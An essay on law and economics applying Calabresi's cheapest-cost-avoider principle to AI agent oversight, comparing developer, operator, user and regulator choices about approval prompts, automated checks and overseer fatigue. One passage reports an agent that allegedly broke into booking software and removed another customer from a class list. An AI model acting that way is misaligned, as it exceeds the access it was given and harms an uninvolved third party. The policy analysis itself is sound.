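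Pardolesi and Tassone, in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, describe a case a Venice court decided this way in 2003. A girl was badly hurt when she fell against the glass wall of her school gym during a lesson. The school installed unbreakable glass only afterwards. The court held the education authorities liable, partly because they were in the best position to control the risk. The girl could have done little except stay out of the class.

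For AI agents, the argument runs:

1. The total cost of mistakes and precautions should be as low as possible.
2. A party that has to pay for mistakes will look for the cheapest way to prevent them.
3. The cost of mistakes should therefore fall on whoever can prevent them most cheaply.
4. That is often the developer.
5. Whoever pays for mistakes should choose the price of attention.
6. The developer should therefore often choose it.

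A hypothetical example shows why this often points to the developer. Suppose an agent with a million users causes $1 million of damage a year, and any one of three precautions would prevent $800,000 of it.

| Who acts | Precaution | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Builds one automated check | $100,000 |
| 10,000 operators | Each spend $60 on writing their own rules | $600,000 |
| A million users | Each spend two more minutes a year reading prompts, at $21.80 an hour | $727,000 |

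Each precaution costs less than it saves. If a court asked only whether a user had been careless, it might say yes, because she could have prevented 80 cents of expected damage with 73 cents' worth of reading. It would name the developer instead if it asked who could have prevented the damage most cheaply.

Developers can also improve a prompt once for everybody. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants approved 55% of unsafe requests when they saw a conventional prompt and 24% when they saw one designed around the consequences of the action. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. But participants who saw the redesigned prompt also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests, 86% instead of 92%.

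Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, agrees that the developer is usually in the best position to prevent harm, and adds that the developer can spread the cost of safety through its prices. But Herbosch thinks it makes little sense to hold only the developer responsible if a doctor knows a tool's error rate and relies on the tool anyway. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, suggests that for financial and legal advice, either the developer or the adviser may be the one who can avoid harm at the lowest cost.

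*Mapping AI Policy* shows how hard it can be to choose who should have prevented a harm. If a user relies on false medical information from an AI system, the developer could have trained it to be more cautious, the operator could have added a warning, and the user could have checked. Reasonable people will disagree about which precaution would have been cheapest. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa prove in *Least-Cost Avoidance* that this uncertainty can lead both parties to take too few precautions. When they can't see each other's costs, neither knows whom a court will hold liable, and each one's precautions also reduce the other's risk of having to pay. The same could easily happen to a developer and an operator who hide their costs from each other.

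The argument's most serious gap is that a developer paying for every mistake, but not for its users' time, will want the agent to ask constantly. In the example above, it could skip the $100,000 check and add the prompts instead, which would cost it almost nothing and its users $727,000. Vendors of drug alerts responded to their fear of lawsuits in much the same way. The party chosen by Calabresi's principle will set a good price only if it also has to pay for the attention it uses, which developers currently do not.

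Coleman, a former student of Calabresi, objects to the emphasis on costs because accidents can also involve wrongs and violations of rights. A father whose seat the refund agent cancels has a complaint against the airline even if preventing the mistake would have cost more than the seat. Coleman also finds it unclear whether Calabresi treats fairness as a limit on reducing costs or as another goal to weigh against it. Calabresi and Melamed list the distribution of wealth and "other justice reasons" alongside efficiency, but they admit that it is hard to say what those other reasons include.

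### A public body

1. Many people whom an agent can harm have no part in the agreement between its developer, operator and user.
2. People who make an agreement tend to neglect costs that fall on outsiders.
3. Outsiders can rarely correct this by bargaining or suing.
4. A public body can set minimums that protect them at a reasonable cost.
5. It should therefore do so.

*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives some support to the claim about neglect. It observes that work on aligning language models with human values has concentrated on the provider and the user, not on third parties. Anthropic and OpenAI now ask their models, in published rules, to consider third parties, though third parties can't give the models instructions.

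Calabresi and Melamed explain why outsiders can't simply bargain to prevent a sale that harms them. If a landowner sells to a polluter, the neighbours suffer. Together they might be willing to pay the owner not to sell, but organising them would be expensive, and each would hope the others paid. A ban on the sale can then be the cheapest solution. Bargaining is even harder with AI agents, because a person at risk may not know the agent exists.

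It is less clear that a public body can choose good minimums. A regulator knows less than the operator about its customers and less than the developer about the model. It could also do harm by requiring a person to approve every action, since overseers would then approve dangerous requests along with harmless ones without checking them. A better minimum would specify results, such as the share of planted errors that a bank's oversight has to catch. This would also be easier to enforce, because an inspector can repeat a test with planted errors far more easily than she can tell whether an overseer was paying attention months ago. *Mapping AI Policy* advises regulators to consider whether they can observe compliance, and notes that the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity does.

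### Four hard cases

The four arguments lead to different answers when the person who pays, the person at risk and the person with the information are not the same.

| Case | Person interrupted decides | Operator decides | Cheapest cost avoider decides | Public body sets a minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An employee whose time is paid for but whose exhaustion is not | Her exhaustion counts if she dares to report it | Only her wages are sure to count | Her employer pays, since it sets her workload | The law can limit her workload |
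| A user who turns off checks at other people's risk | She may do so | Her employer can stop her, if she has one | She or the developer pays for the harm | The law can forbid it |
| Two users with very different incomes | Each names a price, which partly reflects income | The better customer may come first | Larger money losses get more protection | The law can give their time equal value |
| A developer that knows the error rates but not the local stakes | She knows her own stakes but not the error rates | It knows the stakes but not the error rates | The developer or the operator, depending on which mistake it is | The regulator has to get both from others |

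Calabresi's principle doesn't always favour the developer, as the case of the exhausted employee shows. Her employer can hire a second reviewer or move her to other work after lunch, whereas the developer may not know how many agents she oversees. Letting her set her own price may not be kinder, because her employer would see the figure. An employee who values each interruption at $3 when her colleagues say 50 cents may worry about her next appraisal.

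Even asking more questions may not help when a user turns off checks. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), an Australian man told his agent to find him a place in a fitness class that was already full. The agent allegedly broke into the booking software and took another customer off the list. Asking the man first might have stopped it, but he had no right to give away another customer's place, and that customer would still have lost it if he had said yes. The agent needs a rule that blocks actions like this, whatever value anyone puts on the user's attention.

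Differences in income create a problem for any system that pays compensation. Suppose a mistake wastes two hours for each of two users, one who earns $15 an hour and one who earns $150. A developer that had to repay lost earnings would owe the first $30 and the second $300. If the agent is 95% confident and a clerk's review costs $4, it should let the poorer user's case go through unreviewed, because the expected loss is only $1.50, but escalate the richer user's, where the expected loss is $15. Calabresi and Melamed acknowledge the general problem that what counts as efficient depends on how much money people had to begin with. A regulator could require the developer to value both users' hours equally, as the US transport department does for travellers.

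The remaining case is about missing information. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes a file once in 10,000 runs. The expected loss per run is half a cent for a student who would lose $50 worth of work, and $50 for a hospital that would lose $500,000. A prompt that takes 50 cents' worth of attention is wasteful for the student and might be well worth it for the hospital, so no single default can suit both. Similarly, *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) argues that insurers can't price an agent's risk from the model alone, because the same model causes different losses for different customers and tasks.

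The developer could publish the system's error rates and let the operator judge how much an error would matter. Herbosch's proposal fits this arrangement, because he wants developers to tell users about a system's limits, and users to bear more responsibility the better they can judge the risks. A hospital could reasonably take responsibility for its own settings if it knew the error rate, but not if the developer kept that figure secret and left it to guess.

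### When overseeing wears down the overseer

The arguments so far assume that an overseer's attention recovers by the next morning. Mitchell and colleagues argue in their August 2026 position paper that overseeing agents can also erode the skills it requires. They build on an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine takes over more work, its operator gets less practice and becomes less able to step in when it fails.

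Yet the burden of oversight, they say, falls almost entirely on users. Companies tell users to check an agent's work but give them few tools for doing so. A user has to pursue her own goal while judging each step the agent takes, remembering its plan and foreseeing the consequences. Research they cite found that experienced programmers coped by assuming that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

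Mitchell and colleagues also cite studies of AI users who lost skills, thought less critically or became less vigilant, and early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Essay writing is a different task from oversight, and a temporary change in brain activity doesn't establish a lasting loss of skill. Their evidence makes the danger plausible but doesn't show how quickly an overseer's abilities would decline, or whether a month of unassisted work would restore them.

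They suggest that this decline could also affect the agents. Developers often train models on people's reactions. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training may reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make careless approval even more likely. This feedback loop is a hypothesis, and they did not measure it.

To prevent the decline, Mitchell and colleagues want developers and operators to support the overseer's judgement and skill. The table lists some of their proposals, but its last column is not from their paper.

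| Proposal | Who would act | What it would use up |
|---|---|---|
| Have users record their own view before they see the agent's | Developer | Users' time |
| Group related actions into one review | Developer | Some chances to stop a mistake early |
| Plant known errors to test overseers | Operator | Attention, and perhaps trust |
| Make people do the task regularly without AI | Operator | Working hours |
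| Enforce breaks and rotate staff | Operator | Wages |
| Keep the overseer separate from whoever benefits from approval | Operator | A second person's time |

Separating the two roles conflicts with letting the person who is interrupted set the price. A programmer who reviews her own agent's work wants it finished, so she has a reason to approve it. Mitchell and colleagues concede that monitoring overseers also has a drawback. A record of how long employees spend on each review could protect them from overload, but their employer could also use it to decide whom to dismiss.

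They answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but they argue that these can mislead a tired reader or go unread. The third is that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that some of the training used to align models relies on the judgement of people whose attention may already be failing.

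### What better automated checks would settle

The strongest reply to Mitchell and colleagues' paper is that a machine can often do the checking better. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check caught 89% of the dangerous commands and people caught 14%. Breaks and training would have to improve human performance enormously to close that gap. Mitchell and colleagues do recommend automated checks before human review, but only for properties that don't require judgement.

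Automation alone doesn't guarantee good results. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested systems that approve or block a coding agent's commands. On one benchmark, the agent did harm in 19.7% of tasks with no approval system, in 15% to 19% with systems that judged only text, and in 6.7% with CAPER, an approver that also receives a report of the command's effects. In another test, CAPER blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of dangerous tasks and blocked only 1.0% of the matching commands in safe versions of those tasks. Without the effects report, it blocked 61.8% of those safe commands. These tests did not compare the systems with human reviewers.

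Results like these can show who is better at detecting a particular danger, but not how many mistakes are acceptable. When one action in 1,000 is dangerous, for example, the second stage of Claude Code's classifier prevents roughly 800 needless blocks for every extra dangerous action it lets through. If a person had to spend 20 seconds on each of those blocks, at a wage of $90 an hour, stopping that one extra action by removing the second stage would cost about $400. The hospital with $500,000 at stake might pay that, while the student with $50 at stake would be foolish to. They would be right to choose differently, even with the same information about the classifier's accuracy.

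People may also disagree about what counts as dangerous. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) compared an AI judge with a standard set by clinicians on decisions that AI systems made about patients. The AI judge rated 50.0% of the decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% under the clinicians' standard. The two agreed moderately well on whether a final diagnosis was acceptable, but only slightly better than chance on whether a decision was potentially unsafe. The human annotators also agreed with each other least about harm.

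If a hospital adopted the AI judge and had a doctor review every decision it flagged, the doctor would have more than twice as many to review as under the clinicians' standard. The hospital can't say whether the judge is right until it decides how much risk makes a decision unsafe, and patients have at least as much reason as doctors to want a say in that.

### A minimum for others, and a choice for oneself

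Dividing the authority could avoid some of these problems. A user could decide how much attention to give to risks to herself, while a minimum that she can't waive protects everyone else. Calabresi and Melamed call a right "inalienable" if its holder can't sell it. Here, though, the protection belongs to other people, so the user has no right to give it up for them.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a design that could carry this out. Deny rules block dangerous actions unconditionally, allow rules let low-risk actions through, and a person decides the rest. The design sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them. To divide authority, it would also have to consider who would suffer the damage.

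Suppose a programmer's agent is about to run a command with a one in 1,000 chance of destroying $2,000 worth of work. The expected loss is $2. If the work is hers and she would pay $5 to avoid a prompt, the agent can run it without asking. If the work belongs to a colleague, her dislike of prompts should count for less. Her employer or a public body might cap the expected loss to other people at 50 cents per command.

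| Safeguard | Expected loss left to the colleague | Meets the 50-cent limit? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.00 | No |
| A prompt to the user early in her session | $1.66 | No |
| An automated check that catches 89% of dangerous commands | $0.22 | Yes |

The figure for the prompt is the 17% detection rate from the start of sessions in Anthropic's experiment. On these figures, a minimum that required a prompt would interrupt the programmer without protecting her colleague, whereas one that specified the result would protect him without interrupting her. She could then add prompts for her own work.

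The same approach could handle the other hard cases. A limit on reviews per shift would protect the exhausted employee, who may be unable to refuse. Valuing everyone's time equally would keep the minimum from depending on income. A limit in cents would require the developer to disclose its error rates and the operator to estimate the stakes, so neither could leave the whole calculation to the other.

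Some products already partly divide authority. Claude Code's auto mode gives some protection to other people's resources, but a user can bypass it unless her employer has disabled that option. A freelance programmer has no employer, so the developer or the law would have to set the minimum protection.

It won't always be clear who bears the risk of an action. A programmer may think a file is hers when a colleague's program depends on it. An agent that treated every doubtful file as somebody else's would block a lot of harmless work, but one that took her word for it would miss some of the cases where other people most need protection. The operator could reduce the doubt by recording who depends on each file, but keeping those records up to date also takes attention.

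A regulator may also set the minimum too high. It will face an inquiry if it allows a fatal accident, but few people will complain about a rule that wastes a minute of everyone's day. A legislature could correct this by requiring the regulator to estimate the time each rule would take, value everyone's time at the same rate, and explain what harm of at least equal value the rule would prevent.
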